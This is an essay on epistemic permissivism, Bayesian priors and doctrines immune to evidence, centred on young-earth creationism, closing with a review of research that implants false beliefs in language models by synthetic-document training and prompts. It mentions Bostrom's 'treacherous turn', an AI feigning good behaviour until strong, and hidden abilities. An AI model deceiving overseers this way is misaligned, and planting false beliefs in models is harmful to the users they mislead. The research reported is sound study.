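Horowitz's *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"* adapts one of Kelly's examples. Two people have the same evidence about an election. One cares more about believing truths and has a credence of 0.7 that the Democrat will win, while the other cares more about avoiding error and has a credence of 0.6. They would be like two people in a diner, one ordering fries and the other ice cream because their tastes differ, who can each see that the other has ordered sensibly.

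Horowitz argues that this doesn't work for credences. Philosophers measure the inaccuracy of a credence with scoring rules, which give a larger penalty the further the credence is from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false. The linear rule uses the distance itself and the Brier rule squares it. The logarithmic rule uses minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever turned out to be true, so it penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. Someone who is 70% confident can calculate the penalty they should expect from adopting any given credence.

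| Credence adopted | Brier | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.220 | 0.632 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.220 | 0.639 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.300 | infinite | 0.30 |

The Brier and logarithmic rules differ on whether 0.8 is worse than 0.6, but under both, this person does best to keep their credence of 0.7. Someone at 0.6 would also do best to stay there. Rules with this property are called strictly proper, and under all of them the best response to new evidence is to conditionalise. So if two people with strictly proper rules reach 0.7 and 0.6 on the same evidence, the difference must come from their priors, not from their attitudes to truth and error. Under the linear rule, however, anyone with a credence above 0.5 would do best to become certain without any new evidence, which an ideal reasoner can't do.

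James's idea is more promising for all-or-nothing belief. Suppose a true belief earns one point and suspending judgment earns none. Someone who loses one point for a false belief should believe anything they consider more than 50% likely, while someone who loses four should believe only what they consider more than 80% likely. If both have a credence of 70%, the first will believe and the second will suspend judgment. But this can't explain how one person could rationally believe in an old earth and the other in a young one. To believe in a young earth with a credence of 9%, a reasoner would have to be so eager for true beliefs that it would also believe in an old earth.

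### Looking for the correct prior

Uniqueness would be more convincing if somebody could say what the correct prior was. Schoenfield asks what could make one exact number the only rational credence that there are more than three hundred elephants. Uniqueness also implies that there is an exact number of black ravens you must see before it is rational to believe all ravens are black, and it is hard to see how a rational person could work out that the number was 28. Rudolf Carnap tried to find principles that would settle such questions, but the project failed. Schoenfield thinks that defenders of uniqueness must accept a huge number of unexplained facts about rational credence.

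An older proposal, the principle of indifference, is to spread credence evenly over the possibilities. Suppose a reasoner knows only that the earth is between 1,000 and 10 billion years old. If it spreads its credence evenly over the years, it gives an age below 10,000 years a probability of less than one in a million. But it could also spread its credence evenly over orders of magnitude, so that 1,000 to 10,000 years gets the same probability as 1 billion to 10 billion. There are seven of these ranges, so the probability of an age below 10,000 years is then one in seven. Both priors treat the possibilities evenly, and the principle doesn't determine which way of dividing them is right.

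A preference for simplicity has the same problem, because what counts as simple depends on the choice of language or machine. Titelbaum argued in 2010 that any single correct standard would have this problem, since it would have to favour some concepts over others, such as "green" over "grue". A reasoner couldn't learn from observation which concepts to favour, because it would already need to know that to tell what its observations supported. It would therefore have to know which concepts to favour without any observation, or be unable to tell what its evidence supports. Titelbaum finds both options extreme and prefers to give up uniqueness.

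An objective Bayesian could reply that an ideal reasoner might well know such a thing without observation, just as it knows the truths of logic. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, and a correct prior may exist even though nobody has found it. But objective Bayesians don't yet have a prior they all accept, so they can't use one to settle the dispute over Gosse's theory.

### How far apart can rational people be?

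If uniqueness is true, at most one of the two reasoners is rational. Perhaps neither is, since the only rational credence in an old earth might be 99.9%. Feldman thinks that in some disputes one side is unreasonable, and gives belief in astrology as an example. A defender of uniqueness could say the same about Gosse's theory, but would need to support that claim with an argument about priors.

If permissivism is true, the answer depends on which priors are rational and how strongly the evidence distinguishes the hypotheses. Suppose a rational reasoner could start with any credence in a young earth from 1% to 99%, and that an old earth is the only alternative. The table gives the lowest and highest credences rational reasoners could then reach.

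| How much more probable the evidence is if the earth is old | Lowest credence in a young earth | Highest credence in a young earth |
|---|---|---|
| Equally probable | 1% | 99% |
| 100 times | 0.01% | 49.7% |
| 10,000 times | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.000001% | 0.01% |

Even this very generous permissivism leaves almost no room for disagreement about the plain version of the doctrine, on which the rocks should look young, once the evidence is strong. A permissivist who thinks it rational to be 50% confident in that version after the evidence in the last row would also have to accept a prior that favoured it by a million to one.

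Gosse's theory stays in the top row however much evidence there is, so permissivism extends to it only if some rational prior favours it over an old earth. Subjective Bayesians who accept every coherent prior have to say that one does. Other permissivists can reply that no reasonable standard would favour a theory that copies all its predictions from a rival and adds a false past. They can still consistently think that belief in God and atheism are both rational.

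In Schoenfield's main example, someone grows up in a religious community, thinks hard about the arguments and believes in God. They then learn that if they had grown up elsewhere, they would have become an atheist on the same evidence. Schoenfield argues that if both responses to the evidence are rational, this discovery is no reason to lose much confidence. But she assumes that both are rational without arguing for it, so her example doesn't show how far permissivism extends. Permissivism is supposed to be attractive partly because it allows all the parties to a philosophical dispute to be rational, but Walker argues in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* that in many such disputes it can't.

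*Extreme Permissivism Revisited* argues that the same evidence never permits both belief and disbelief. Its argument relies on likelihoods (the probability of the evidence given each hypothesis) being objective, and places no substantive constraints on priors. However, the two reasoners who disagree about Gosse's theory agree on all the likelihoods, so any criticism of either reasoner has to be about its prior.

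It may be unclear what it means to call one of the two reasoners irrational. Schoenfield, in *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, suggests that on some views the dispute between permissivists and their opponents is close to merely verbal. An objective Bayesian would call at least one of the reasoners irrational, and a Bayesian who accepts every coherent prior would call them both rational. The two Bayesians could still agree about what each reasoner believes, how it came to believe it, and what it will predict about the next fossil. Calling a reasoner irrational adds something to that shared description only if it gives the reasoner a reason to change its prior, and that reason can't come from anything the reasoner will ever observe.

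## Must a doctrine that survives all evidence rest on something other than observation?

The geologist Kurt Wise has a doctorate from Harvard and believes in a young earth, and he says openly that geology is not his reason. He tells the story in *In Six Days*, a 1999 collection of essays by fifty scientists who believe in creation. In eighth grade he did a science fair project on evolution and couldn't reconcile what he had learned with Genesis. A couple of years later, he spent months cutting out of a Bible every verse he would have to give up if evolution were true. When he finished, he couldn't lift what was left without it tearing in two.

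Wise decided that he had to choose, and he chose the Bible because through it he had come to know Jesus, whom he thought of as a real friend. He still thinks there are scientific reasons for accepting a young earth, but they aren't why he accepts one. He writes that if all the evidence went against creationism, he would be the first to admit it, but he would remain a creationist because "that is what the Word of God seems to indicate".

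The biologist Richard Dawkins, in an article published by the Council for Democratic and Secular Humanism (2001), quoted this passage and took it to mean that Wise would "deny the evidence". But Wise says he would admit what the evidence supported and believe something else. Dawkins also describes a case in which Wise followed the evidence against his own side. Wise examined supposed human bones from ancient coal deposits and concluded that they were lumps of an iron mineral. Real human bones in those deposits would have been a disaster for the theory of evolution.

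### Where the support comes from

Suppose an ideal reasoner has seen all the evidence and is more confident in a doctrine D than in its rival R. Bayes' theorem lets us work backwards to where it started:

prior odds of D to R = posterior odds / likelihood ratio

If the observations are equally probable on D and R, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the prior odds equal the posterior odds. If the observations favour R, the prior odds favoured D even more than the posterior odds do. A reasoner who is 90% confident in D after seeing evidence a thousand times more probable on R must have started with odds of 9,000 to 1 in favour of D. Either way, the reasoner preferred D before the observations, so something else produced that preference.

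A similar argument applies to a doctrine that would survive any evidence. An ideal reasoner's present credence is an average of its possible later credences, so if every observation it thinks possible would leave it more than 90% confident in the doctrine, it is already that confident before observing anything.

Neither argument applies to a belief merely because it has survived all the evidence so far. The belief that the earth is round has survived every observation because the observations support it, and different photographs from space would have refuted it. The conclusion is only that a fixed doctrine has a non-empirical source, which could be a prior, an intuition or a commitment of faith. The doctrine may still be true and reasonable.

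### Hume and the sunrise

Believers often reply that scientists rely on non-empirical sources too. Walter, an engineer writing in *In Six Days*, points out that the scientific method relies on principles that people have to accept "by faith", the first being that the universe is orderly.

David Hume made the underlying point in the eighteenth century, when he asked why anyone expects the future to resemble the past. Logic doesn't require it to, since there is no contradiction in supposing that the sun won't rise tomorrow. Experience can't establish that it will either, because anyone who argues from past experience is already assuming that the future will resemble the past.

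Hume's problem also arises for ideal reasoners. One that is certain each sunrise is like the toss of a fair coin will never learn to expect the next, just as Dora never learned from an endless run of 0s. To learn anything, it would have needed a different prior, which it could not have acquired by observing sunrises.

Walter is therefore right that scientists rely on something they haven't observed, but they need much less of it than the word "faith" suggests. Suppose another reasoner gives 99% credence to the coin-toss hypothesis and 1% to the hypothesis that the sun rises every day. Ten sunrises multiply the odds of the second hypothesis by 1,024 and raise its credence to about 91%. The reasoner only had to leave some chance that nature is orderly, not assume that it is. One morning without a sunrise would reduce its credence in the second hypothesis to zero. Hume's problem remains, because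 the reasoner could instead have given the 1% to the hypothesis that the sun rises ten times and then stops.

If every reasoner has a non-empirical source, a fixed doctrine may still differ in that its source specifies particular facts. Someone whose prior allows for order must learn from observation which regularities there are, whereas Wise gets the length of the creation week and a worldwide flood from his source. This difference is real but only one of degree, and it isn't a fault in itself, since a detective may also begin with a particular suspect in mind.

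Another suggestion is that the doctrine is exempt from revision, but for an ideal reasoner the laws of logic and probability are exempt too. It helps to combine the two suggestions.

| What the reasoner starts with | Does it name particular facts about the world? | Could observations overturn it? |
|---|---|---|
| The laws of logic and probability | No | No |
| A strong expectation that nature is orderly, short of certainty | No | Yes |
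| A strong expectation that the earth is young and will look young | Yes | Yes |
| A preference for Gosse's theory over an old earth | Yes | No |
| Certainty that the earth is young | Yes | No |

Science requires the laws of logic and some openness to order, but accepting those doesn't commit anyone to a claim that is both as specific as a date and immune to observation. Hawke, an environmental consultant and another contributor to *In Six Days*, treats that immunity as an advantage. He calls the Bible a fixed frame of reference, and science and logic changing ones. A fixed frame is useful if it is right, but the fact that it is fixed is not evidence that it is right.

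### Belief in God as a starting point

Bertrand Russell said that if he died and God asked why he hadn't believed, he would reply that there had not been enough evidence. Plantinga (1981), in *Is Belief in God Properly Basic?*, rejects the assumption behind this answer, that belief in God is reasonable only if the believer can support it with other beliefs.

Plantinga calls a belief basic if its holder doesn't infer it from anything else. "I had breakfast this morning" is normally basic, because people remember breakfast rather than infer that they had it. On an old and influential view, a belief is *properly* basic, or reasonable to hold without argument, only if it is self-evident or its holder can't be wrong about it, as with the belief that one's own knee hurts. Plantinga objects that this rule doesn't meet its own standard. The rule isn't self-evident, people can be wrong about it, and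 nobody has derived it from premises that meet the standard.

So other beliefs may be properly basic too, and Plantinga thinks that some of these are about God. A person who looks at the stars may find themselves believing that God made all this, and a person who has done something wrong may find themselves believing that God disapproves. They don't infer these beliefs, but the beliefs are grounded in their circumstances, as a belief about a tree is grounded in how things look.

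The obvious worry is that anyone could defend any belief this way. Plantinga's example is the Great Pumpkin, who supposedly returns every Halloween. He replies that rejecting one rule about which beliefs are properly basic doesn't commit him to accepting every belief, and that people should find a better rule by starting from clear examples. Christians will count belief in God among the examples and others won't, but Plantinga says the Christian community is responsible to its own examples, not to other people's. He reports in *The Foundations of Theism* that Philip Quinn thought this method defective. The difficulty is that a community of pumpkin believers could start from its own examples too.

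The philosopher Michael Martin made the objection more precise by arguing that if Christians may claim their basic beliefs are rational, so may devil worshippers and flat-earthers. In *Son of Great Pumpkin?*, Plantinga agrees that people with bizarre beliefs might be doing their honest best with what they have been taught. But they may lack "warrant", which a belief has when it comes from faculties that are designed to reach the truth and are working properly in suitable conditions. If Christianity is true, God probably gave people a way of sensing his presence, which would give their belief warrant. If voodoo began in a mistake, its followers' belief lacks warrant, however similar their reasoning. Plantinga grants that followers of several other religions could probably make the same case as Christians.

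That answers Martin, but it means a person can't use warrant to find out whether Christianity is true, because they would already have to know that to tell whether the belief has warrant. Plantinga accepts this and doesn't claim to have shown that Christian belief has warrant. An ideal reasoner must conditionalise on the feeling of God's presence as it would on any other experience. If the feeling is more probable if God exists than if he doesn't, it is evidence. Otherwise, the belief comes from the prior.

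Plantinga's view does little to support the young-earth doctrine in any case. He can quickly answer Russell's hypothesis that the world is only five minutes old, because "I had breakfast more than an hour ago" entails that it is older. But nobody remembers the world's first week, so memory can't support the young-earth doctrine in the same way. Basic beliefs can also be overturned. If you see what looks like a sheep in a field, and the farmer then tells you that there are no sheep there but that a neighbour's dog looks just like one from a distance, you stop believing there is a sheep there, even though you never inferred that belief from anything.

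### Perceiving God

*Reason and Belief* (2008) lists William Alston with Plantinga among the "reformed epistemologists", named for John Calvin's Protestant tradition. Alston went further in treating religious experience as a kind of perception. In *Perceiving God* (1991) he argued that God can seem present to people, comforting or strengthening them, much as a tree seems present to someone looking at it. Sceptics want proof that such experiences are reliable. Alston replied that nobody can prove that the ordinary senses are reliable without using them, since people check their eyes with their hands, or with instruments they have to read. If it is reasonable to trust the senses without such a proof, it may also be reasonable to trust an established religious practice, unless there is a particular reason not to.

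If Alston is right, a doctrine that rests on religious experience rests on observation, so the argument about non-empirical sources doesn't apply to it. An ideal reasoner with all the evidence would then have to consider the experiences of mystics as well as the geological evidence.

Mystics in different religions report experiences that support incompatible doctrines. Suppose there are five such religions, and the experiences are equally vivid and frequent in all of them. At most one is right where they disagree, so people in at least four of them are having convincing experiences that support false doctrines. If followers of a false religion are as likely to have such experiences as followers of a true one, the likelihood ratio for a religion's distinctive claims is 1. The experiences could still favour something all five religions share, such as the existence of some divine being.

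Alston regarded this as the most serious difficulty for his view. He conceded that it weakens the believer's justification but denied that it removes it. He asked readers to imagine that other cultures saw the physical world differently, perhaps as a continuous fluid instead of separate objects, and that nobody had a neutral way to find out who was right. He thought it would be sensible for us to go on trusting our own way of seeing, since it serves us well. That may be true of people who have no other way to get around a room. But if all five religions serve their followers equally well, the fact that a believer already follows one of them is no evidence that it is true.

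### Hinges

Another defence starts from G. E. Moore's claim to know for certain that the earth had existed for a long time before his birth. In *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein (1969) thought that Moore was wrong to call this knowledge, because people take it for granted whenever they weigh evidence about anything else, rather than believing it on the strength of evidence. He compared such beliefs to the hinges that must stay put for a door to turn. Wittgenstein also imagined a king brought up to believe that the world began with him. Moore might bring the king to look at the world differently, but this would be a conversion rather than a proof.

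*Quasi-fideism and epistemic relativism* (Pritchard, 2022) applies this idea to religion. Pritchard holds that all reasoning depends on an unreasoned certainty that one isn't radically mistaken about everything, which takes specific forms such as being sure that one has hands. Fideism is the view that religious belief rests on faith and not on reason. Pritchard calls his position "quasi-fideism" because he thinks that only the most basic religious convictions are beyond reasons, and that non-religious beliefs have a similar basis. A believer's other religious beliefs are open to ordinary rational criticism.

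Pritchard (2025), in *Religious Hinge Commitments and Ideology*, sets three conditions for a hinge commitment. Doubting it would call the person's whole worldview into question, it seems obvious to them, and their certainty is visceral and shows in how they act. "There exists a God" doesn't qualify, because someone could accept it dispassionately because of an argument. "God loves me and wants what is best for me" might qualify.

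This may allow people to treat anything as a hinge. Coliva (2025), in *Against Quasi-Fideism*, gives the example of an ancient Roman brought up to be viscerally certain that the stars influence human affairs. Pritchard's account seems to imply that the Roman's predictions about a war are as rational as anyone else's. Coliva also denies that religious convictions are like the conviction that one has hands. Someone who had to give up that conviction could no longer trust their eyes, whereas someone who loses their faith may suffer terribly but can still reason about everyday matters.

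Pritchard answers this in part by arguing that a hinge can't conflict with a person's other beliefs, because it depends on them. Most people are certain that they have hands, but a patient waking up in hospital after an explosion would have to look. This requirement excludes delusions, such as the conviction that impostors have replaced one's family, since these clash with much else that the patient believes. It also lets hinges change. Moore was certain that he had never been to the moon, but people would gradually lose that certainty about themselves if trips there became routine. Pritchard also excludes conspiracy theories, because nobody is viscerally certain of a theory. Coliva still doubts that two people could settle a disagreement about something so central to how each of them thinks. Bagheri Noaparast (2025) adds in *God Unhinged?* that believers themselves see suffering as a rational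 challenge to the existence of God, which they couldn't do if God's existence were a hinge.

Whether or not Pritchard's account of faith is right, his restrictions rule out a fixed doctrine about the earth's age as a hinge. "The earth is about 6,000 years old" is calculated from a text, and is closer to a theory than to "I have hands". In the situation Wise imagines, he would also hold the doctrine while admitting that all the evidence was against it, but Pritchard says a hinge can't openly conflict with everything else its holder accepts.

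### Faith as a decision

William James thought that people sometimes have a right to believe ahead of the evidence. In *The Will to Believe* (1896) he limited this right to choices that a person can't settle by intellect and that are live, forced and momentous. A choice is live if both options have some appeal, and forced if there is no way to avoid choosing. Someone who waits for proof before deciding about religion will miss whatever good it offers, just as surely as someone who rejects it. In such cases, James said, our "passional nature" may decide.

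The choice between an old earth and a young one isn't obviously forced, since a person can say that they don't know. The plain young-earth doctrine also fails James's condition that the intellect can't settle the question, because rocks provide evidence of the earth's age. Gosse's theory meets that condition, but few people find it a live option.

In *Can It Be Rational to Have Faith?* (2012), Lara Buchak argues that having faith in a claim means being willing to take a risk on it without first looking for more evidence. This seems irrational, because someone who maximises expected value never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. But Buchak thinks a rational person may also give extra weight to the chance of a bad result, and such a person can sometimes expect to do worse by looking.

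Suppose a woman is 90% confident that God exists and is thinking of entering a convent. She values convent life at 100 if God exists and 0 if not, and her present life at 50 either way. She dislikes risk, so she treats a 90% chance of a gain as worth 0.9², or 81%, of the gain.

1. If she enters now, the choice is worth 0.81 × 100 = 81 to her.
2. She could first investigate further. There is a 10% chance that this will discourage her if God exists, and a 50% chance if God doesn't.
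3. A discouraging result would lower her credence to 64%. The convent would then be worth only 0.64² × 100, or about 41, so she would stay at home.
4. Investigating first therefore gives her a 95% chance of getting at least 50 and an 81% chance of getting 100. By the same method, this is worth 0.95² × 50 + 0.81² × 50, or about 78.

By her own standards, she does slightly better to commit now. The main drawback of investigating is that she might be talked out of something true.

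These figures are invented, but they illustrate what faith is on this account. The woman's credence is 90% whether or not she has faith, and it would fall if she met contrary evidence. Faith affects what she does and what she looks into. In later work Buchak argued that faith can also mean keeping a commitment after the evidence has turned against it, but this too is about action. An ideal reasoner could keep the Sabbath or stay loyal to a church in this way, but it couldn't stay confident in the same way that the earth is young. Nor could it protect that confidence by avoiding further evidence if it had already seen all of it.

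Wise's statement makes good sense if "I would still be a creationist" expresses a commitment of this sort. He would then be saying which side he is on, not how probable he thinks creationism is. But he seems to mean that he would still think the earth was young.

### Religion as a hypothesis

The philosopher Richard Swinburne, by contrast, argues that evidence supports the existence of God. The universe exists, obeys simple laws and contains conscious beings, and Swinburne thinks all of this is more probable if there is a God than if there isn't. He argues that reports of miracles and religious experiences further raise the probability that God exists.

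In *The Resurrection of God Incarnate* (2003) Swinburne put numbers on part of the case:

1. The probability that God exists, given the general evidence, is 1/2.
2. If God exists, the probability that he would at some point live a human life of the kind Christians describe is 1/2. Together these make 1/4.
3. If he did so, the probability of historical evidence like the evidence about Jesus is 1/10.
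4. If he did not, the probability of such evidence is 1/1,000.

The posterior probability is therefore

(1/4 × 1/10) / (1/4 × 1/10 + 3/4 × 1/1,000) = 0.97

Most of the dispute is about the inputs. If the prior probability that God exists were 1/1,000 instead of 1/2, the same historical evidence would leave the conclusion at about 5%. Swinburne defends a substantial prior by arguing that God is a very simple hypothesis. A being with unlimited power and knowledge needs no explanation of why its power stops at some point, as a being with limited power would. Dawkins argues the reverse, that anything able to design a universe must be extremely complicated. The length of a description depends on the language, and no observation determines which language to use, so the shortness of the phrase "unlimited knowledge" doesn't by itself show that the hypothesis is simple. Swinburne's argument therefore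 also has a non-empirical part, but every reasoner needs that part, and the evidence provides much of the support for his conclusion.

Because Swinburne's conclusion depends on evidence, new evidence could also count against it. Suppose archaeologists found remains in Jerusalem, a discovery a thousand times more probable if Jesus had stayed in his tomb than if he had risen. Swinburne's 97% would fall to about 3%. Someone who believes on Swinburne's grounds can be very confident, and right, without holding a fixed doctrine.

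The same is true of someone who accepts a young earth on the testimony of scripture, if they treat the testimony as evidence. Suppose a reasoner believes the earth is young because it is 99.9% sure that Genesis is truthful and describes ordinary days, and would otherwise think the earth old. If the geological evidence is a million times more probable on an old earth than on a young one, the reasoner's credence in a young earth falls to about 0.1%. The reasoner must then conclude that Genesis is mistaken or that it has misread the text. Many Christians drew the second conclusion. According to *The Evolution of Creationism*, conservative Christians generally accepted by the end of the nineteenth century that geology should guide how they read the Bible, while the forerunners of modern creationism kept their literal reading regardless of the geological evidence.

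Wise won't let geological evidence affect his reading of the Bible. But he writes that the Bible *seems* to indicate a young earth, so a better understanding of Genesis might presumably change his mind. He has also told Baptist Press that people who have taken a position on the earth's age "aren't at all convinced by evidence".

### Suffering as evidence

If the order of the universe can be evidence for God, other facts can be evidence against God. William Rowe's example is a deer that dies in agony in a forest fire, unseen by anyone. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow this only if some greater good required it. Nobody can think of such a good, so there probably isn't one, and therefore such a God probably doesn't exist. If suffering of this kind has a probability of 0.9 without God and 0.3 with God, it cuts the odds on God's existence to a third of what they were.

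Sceptical theists object to the step from "nobody can think of a reason" to "there probably isn't one". Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, summarises Michael Bergmann's version, in which people have no good reason to think that the goods and evils they know about are representative of all those that exist. God would know about the rest. In Bayesian terms, nobody is in a position to say that the deer's suffering is less probable if God exists than if God doesn't.

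An ideal reasoner must assign the deer's suffering some probability, but it could assign the same one whether or not God exists, making the likelihood ratio 1. The suffering would then not be evidence against God, but belief in God would also lose some of its support. If people know too little about God's purposes to say that he would probably prevent pointless suffering, it is hard to see how they know enough to say that he would probably create an orderly universe. For this reason, Swinburne instead tries to identify the goods that suffering makes possible, such as the freedom to make choices that matter, and accepts the risk that readers won't find them good enough.

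Danaher finds the same pattern in an argument about artificial intelligence. Some people propose testing an advanced AI in a closed environment and releasing it once it has behaved well for long enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replies that an AI with harmful goals might behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending, which he calls the "treacherous turn". Good behaviour would then be about as probable from a dangerous AI as from a safe one, so it would hardly help to tell them apart. In a summary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Danaher conceded one difference between the two cases. He had suggested that some existing AI might already be hiding its abilities, and a critic answered that people knew a lot about how those systems worked. Engineers can examine a machine's workings as well as its behaviour, whereas the sceptical theist thinks we may never be able to know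 God's reasons.

The reply raises a further problem for anyone in Wise's position. Danaher summarizes an argument by Erik Wielenberg and Stephen Law that, if God may have reasons beyond human understanding for permitting any amount of suffering, he may also have such reasons for saying things that aren't true. A creationist could appeal to God's unknown purposes to explain why the rocks look old, but God might then also have unknown reasons for misleading readers of Genesis.

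## Do today's AI models keep false beliefs in the face of evidence?

Researchers can train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to treat a false claim as true. They can then argue with it, show it contrary evidence and examine its inner workings. Nobody can do a similar experiment on Kurt Wise, rerunning his education to find out what would have changed his mind about the age of the earth. However, a language model is not an ideal reasoner, and people disagree about whether it has beliefs at all.

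### How a model comes to assert something

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside it so that its predictions match the training text more closely, which is different from conditionalising. An ideal reasoner that reads a claim has to consider how likely someone was to write it if it were false. If the reasoner knows that a propagandist would have published the same thousand articles whether or not a story was true, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the articles don't change its credence in the story. But a model trained on the articles may learn to repeat the story.

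In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented documents that treated a false claim as true. In one version, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and that its purpose was to make language models believe something false. The notice made little or no difference to whether the model believed the claim, except when the claim was absurd. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly, it easily recognised that such documents were untrustworthy. It also made no difference to the model's belief whether the documents attributed the claim to well-known institutions, to invented ones or to nobody.

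Another difficulty is that a model can assert something without treating it as true in any other way. If a user asks it to play Aristotle, it will write that the sun goes round the earth. An ideal reasoner has credences by definition, but researchers have to infer a model's beliefs from its behaviour.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether this inference is worth making. They gave models 500 cases in each of three subjects: kidney disease, the hidden-role party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. If a model has something like a credence, a single number for each case should be enough to predict all 16. For the most capable models, predictions made this way ordered pairs of answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time. They were much less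 accurate for weaker models.

So it makes sense to talk about what a capable model believes, at least in cases like these. But Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs change while it reasons, before it receives any new information, whereas an ideal reasoner's credences change only when it receives new information.

### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth, which is how far an implanted belief behaves like something the model learned in its original training. It has three parts:

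1. **Generality.** The model uses the claim in tasks that never mention it. If it believes that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, this should affect the code it writes for a smart oven, and even its estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining equipment.
2. **Robustness.** The model keeps asserting the claim when someone challenges it or tells it to examine its own beliefs.
3. **Internal representation.** The claim produces the same kind of activity inside the model as statements it treats as true. Researchers check this with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones by the activity they produce.

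Researchers implanted 24 false claims, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available model that is now well behind the best. The claims had four levels of plausibility.

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| A conceivable but false event before then | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
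| A subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| A claim that contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

Telling the model to accept a claim produced shallow beliefs, which it used in its work but often abandoned under pressure. Editing the model's weights directly to change particular facts rarely produced a coherent belief. Training on synthetic documents worked much better, and most of the resulting beliefs were general and robust.

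In one test, the researchers told the trained models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This barely reduced how often the models asserted the implanted claims. In another, a second model argued against an implanted claim and pointed out contradictions over four turns of conversation. The trained models mostly kept asserting the claim, and some tried to persuade the second model of it.

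For example, in August 2022 Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. The researchers trained a model to believe that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. When its opponent objected that such a narrow vote could hardly have had immediate legal effects, the model replied that high turnout in rural counties had carried the amendment and that court challenges were ongoing. These details came from the invented story the researchers had used to make the claim believable.

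Models also made excuses when the researchers pointed out facts about the world that conflicted with an implanted claim, typically replying that the matter "requires a nuanced understanding". An ideal reasoner would have lost confidence with each improbable excuse, but the models kept asserting their claims much as before.

### Thinking for longer

Slocum and colleagues found that longer reasoning did not consistently reduce a model's belief in false claims they had implanted. They tested six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They lengthened the reasoning in four ways, such as asking for up to 30 steps or telling the model to imagine that it had a full working day. Telling it to think critically and look for contradictions did not consistently reduce its belief either.

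The transcripts suggest why. The model trained on the cake claim acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. Models that took one side early in their reasoning switched to the other no more than 10% of the time. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training in reasoning may not reward models for questioning what they firmly believe. The researchers stopped the reasoning at about 1,200 tokens (roughly 900 words) because beyond that the model only repeated itself.

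Belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge broke down easily. A model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked what was wrong with a passage stating the law, the model correctly identified the law as the error. An ideal reasoner has the same credence in the law however the question is asked.

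The probe results were similar. An ordinary truth probe classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The researchers then used a smaller model to train a stricter probe to find implanted falsehoods. It caught most of them but missed every claim about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

The training worked better for false claims that the original model found more probable. This is a little like the effect of a prior, but an ideal reasoner with the same prior would have ignored documents it knew were fabricated.

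### When the evidence turns up in a search

An opponent in a debate offers arguments, which an ideal reasoner would already have thought of. Slocum and colleagues also gave the trained models something closer to new evidence. They made it appear that the model had run a web search and found a detailed, correct account that contradicted the implanted claim. Belief in the claim fell substantially, and far more than when they told the model to scrutinise itself. So these beliefs weren't fixed doctrines in the full sense, since some observations could dislodge them.

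The researchers then ran the test in reverse, giving the original model a search result that supported the false claim. For most kinds of claim, the false account misled the original model about as often as the true account corrected the trained one. The trained models had changed their answers because models tend to accept authoritative sources they are shown, not because they had rediscovered the truth.

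A model that is easily swayed both toward the truth and away from it may still be reasoning well. Suppose an ideal reasoner is 99% sure that cakes bake at 450°F, and thinks a search result recommending 350°F is a thousand times more likely if 350°F is right than if 450°F is. One such result lowers its credence in 450°F to about 9%. If it had started out 99% sure of the correct temperature, 350°F, an equally convincing false result would have lowered its credence in that to about 9% too.

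The models' treatment of sources is harder to reconcile with ideal reasoning. When the contrary account appeared in a conversation or a task, it had more effect if its source seemed more authoritative. During training, the source's apparent credibility hardly mattered. The same model can therefore discount an unreliable source in a conversation but absorb its claims during training.

### Believing whatever the prompt says

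Slocum and colleagues' method requires a new round of training for every claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a single model that would believe any claim its prompt labelled as a fact. They counted an answer as showing belief only if it relied on the claim without mentioning that the claim came from the prompt.

The original version of the main model, Qwen3-8B, met this standard 9% of the time on simple questions about claims it had never trained on. That rose to 65% after training on 100 other claims and 86% after training on 10,000. In a similar test, the model's prompt stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, and a user asked how old the company was. The model reasoned that it "remembered" the founding date and calculated an age of 28.

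The researchers challenged these beliefs by asking the model whether it was sure, then telling it that authoritative references stated the opposite. It held on to the claim less often than models trained on documents about that one claim.

The result also looked different in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. It acted on the claims about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt as its source at most 20% of the time. Most of its apparent belief was therefore prompt-following. Training the smaller model not to mention the prompt raised its score, but Sutradhar and Roger point out that this may only have taught it to hide where the claim came from.

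For further evidence, they translated the smaller model's internal activity into words. When the original model dealt with a false claim in its prompt, the translation tended to include words such as "false" and "wrong". In the trained model, those words appeared about as rarely for a false claim as for a true one. This suggests that the smaller model was doing more than playing along, although such readings are indirect.

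### Giving up the truth

If models can hold on to false claims through a debate, we might expect them to hold on to obvious truths at least as well. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 out of five such truths: the earth is round, people landed on the moon, evolution is true, Madrid is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 4.

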